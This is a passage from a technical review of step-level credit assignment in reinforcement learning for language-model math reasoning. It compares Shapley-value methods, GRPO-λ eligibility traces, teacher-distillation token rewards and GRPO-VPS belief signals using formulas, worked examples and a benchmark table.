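A different approach treats the steps as partners who share the credit for a result. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the steps in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes when it arrives. For $n$ steps,

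$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all steps and $v(S)$ is the value of having only the steps in $S$. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, this is the only division that satisfies a set of fairness conditions, including equal credit for equal contributors, none for irrelevant ones, and credits that add up to the total.

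In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to reasoning by rearranging a solution's steps into alternative chains. They report that the method outperforms GRPO, VinePPO and SPO, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and token savings of up to 18.1% across seven benchmarks. An exact calculation would take a lot of computation, since ten steps have 1,024 subsets. Some rearranged chains would also use a result before deriving it, so their values may be weak evidence about the original solution.

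The policy gradient requires each line's advantage given the lines before it, which can differ from a fair division of credit. Suppose two lines of a solution both warn against counting multiples of 6 twice, and either one is enough to raise the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.65. An ordinary Shapley value gives each line +0.20. The correct advantage is +0.40 for the first line and zero for the second, because repeating the warning doesn't raise the chance of success any further.

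*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) divides credit in a related way among segments of text in recommendation tasks. It uses this division for potential-based reward shaping, which in its standard form leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Eligibility traces

GRPO-λ, a different method from Sullivan's λ-GRPO, borrows the $\lambda$ setting from PPO. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, rewrite PPO's update using eligibility traces, which pass each new piece of feedback back to earlier tokens with decreasing strength:

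$$\sum_t A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)=\sum_t\delta_t\sum_{l=0}^{t}\lambda^l\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{t-l})$$

This omits discounting. In PPO, $\delta_t$ is the critic's change of prediction at token $t$, so it can locate a mistake. GRPO-λ has no critic and replaces every $\delta_t$ with the rollout's single advantage $A$. If we collect the terms for a token with $m$ tokens left, counting itself, its total weight before clipping is

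$$A\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{m-1})=A\,\frac{1-\lambda^m}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.99$, the last token has a weight of 1, the hundredth token from the end has a weight of 63, and much earlier tokens have weights of almost 100. The weights depend only on position, so a mistake gets the same credit as a correct step in the same place.

Parthasarathi and colleagues report an average gain over GRPO of more than 3 points on five mathematics benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the gain was more than 4 points, but about 2 of those points come from a 10-point rise on the 2024 AIME, which amounts to three problems. A variant that applies the traces directly as weights also beat GRPO, even though it favours late tokens over early ones, the reverse of the formula above. Since opposite weightings both helped, the gains are hard to explain as better credit for particular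 steps.

### A teacher's probabilities

A stronger model can provide a signal for every token without learning to score steps. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the rollouts and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the same tokens. A common token reward is

$$d_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Averaged over the policy's choices at a given prefix, this is the negative KL divergence between the two models, which is highest when they agree.

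Shen and colleagues distinguish pure distillation, which drops the outcome reward, from hybrids that add the teacher's signal to GRPO's update. A hybrid can put the signal in the advantage, the probability ratio or a separate term of the objective.

In the rollout that ended in 83, a good teacher would locate the error slightly earlier than a PRM. After the two correct lines, it would give a high probability to a line about numbers divisible by both 2 and 3. If the policy gave "So" a probability of 0.5 at that point and the teacher gave it 0.05, "So" would get a credit of −2.3. Once the policy had written "So 50 + 33 =", both models would give "83" a high probability because the arithmetic is correct, and that token would get about zero.

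The signal measures agreement with the teacher, so it also penalises sound methods that the teacher would rarely use and passes on the teacher's mistakes. Shen and colleagues add that the signal's usefulness depends on the quality of the rollouts and the stability of the updates.

The policy can also act as its own teacher if the program shows it the known answer. Bayes' rule explains what an ideal teacher of this kind would measure. For a prefix $h$ and next token $y_t$,

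$$\log\frac{P(y_t\mid h,\text{right answer})}{P(y_t\mid h)}=\log\frac{V(h,y_t)}{V(h)}$$

where $V$ is the chance of reaching the right answer. The token reward would therefore be progress on a logarithmic scale, without any continuations. A real language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, however. Having seen the answer, it may favour a jump straight to 67 that no policy without the answer could justify.

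### Belief in the known answer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, measure a similar change without a teacher. They divide each rollout at uncertain tokens, append the known answer $y^*$ after each segment and compute the probability that the policy gives it:

$$C_k=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k}),\qquad A_k=r-\text{mean}(\mathbf r)+\alpha\,(C_k-C_{k-1})$$

Here $z_{\le k}$ is the text up to the end of segment $k$, $r$ is the rollout's reward, $\mathbf r$ is the vector of the group's rewards, and $\alpha=1.2$. The method needs a known answer but no extra rollouts or second model.

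Suppose the probability the policy assigns to 67 starts at 0.10 and moves to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.02 over the three lines of the rollout that ended in 83. If two of the group's eight answers are right, the lines get advantages of −0.19, −0.19 and −0.47. The third line, which contains the mistake, gets the largest penalty, but the two correct lines still get a negative advantage.

The probability a policy assigns to the answer (the belief signal) is only a rough substitute for value. A policy may be about to derive 67 without yet giving it a high probability, and a lucky guess can raise the probability more than a careful derivation. In an ablation on MATH, accuracy was 68.8% with the outcome reward alone, 50.1% with the belief signal alone and 72.0% with both.

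Wang and colleagues also checked the signal against PRM800K's human labels and found an F1 between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. If this F1 is for correct steps and 61% of the steps were correct, marking every step correct would give an F1 of 0.76.

GRPO-VPS is the only one of these methods that its developers tested directly against a PRM in their main experiments. They used the same GRPO training pipeline for both, with Skywork PRMs of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over four runs of each test:

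| Policy and training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 46.9 | 18.3 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, Skywork PRM | 50.0 | 11.7 | 71.4 | 29.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO-VPS | 55.0 | 15.0 | 72.2 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 62.5 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 36.8 | 51.2 |
| 7B, Skywork PRM | 63.8 | 30.0 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 |
| 7B, GRPO-VPS | 64.8 | 31.7 | 75.6 | 37.2 | 52.3 |

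With the smaller policy, GRPO-VPS beat the PRM on all four tests. With the larger one, it led by 0.3 points overall, but that lead came entirely from the two smallest tests. The methods tied on MATH, and the PRM scored 1.6 points higher on OlympiadBench.

The Skywork PRMs were also fairly weak baselines, given their results on *ProcessBench* and in Tiwari and colleagues' attacks, so a stronger PRM might have done better.

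Wang and colleagues also tested a public 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME. It averaged 50.1%, less than GRPO-VPS, but scored higher on MATH (78.3%) and OlympiadBench (42.2%). Its lower average comes from the 2024 AIME, where it scored 15.0% and solved five fewer problems than GRPO-VPS. The model was trained in a separate project, so its scores reflect differences in training as well as in credit assignment.
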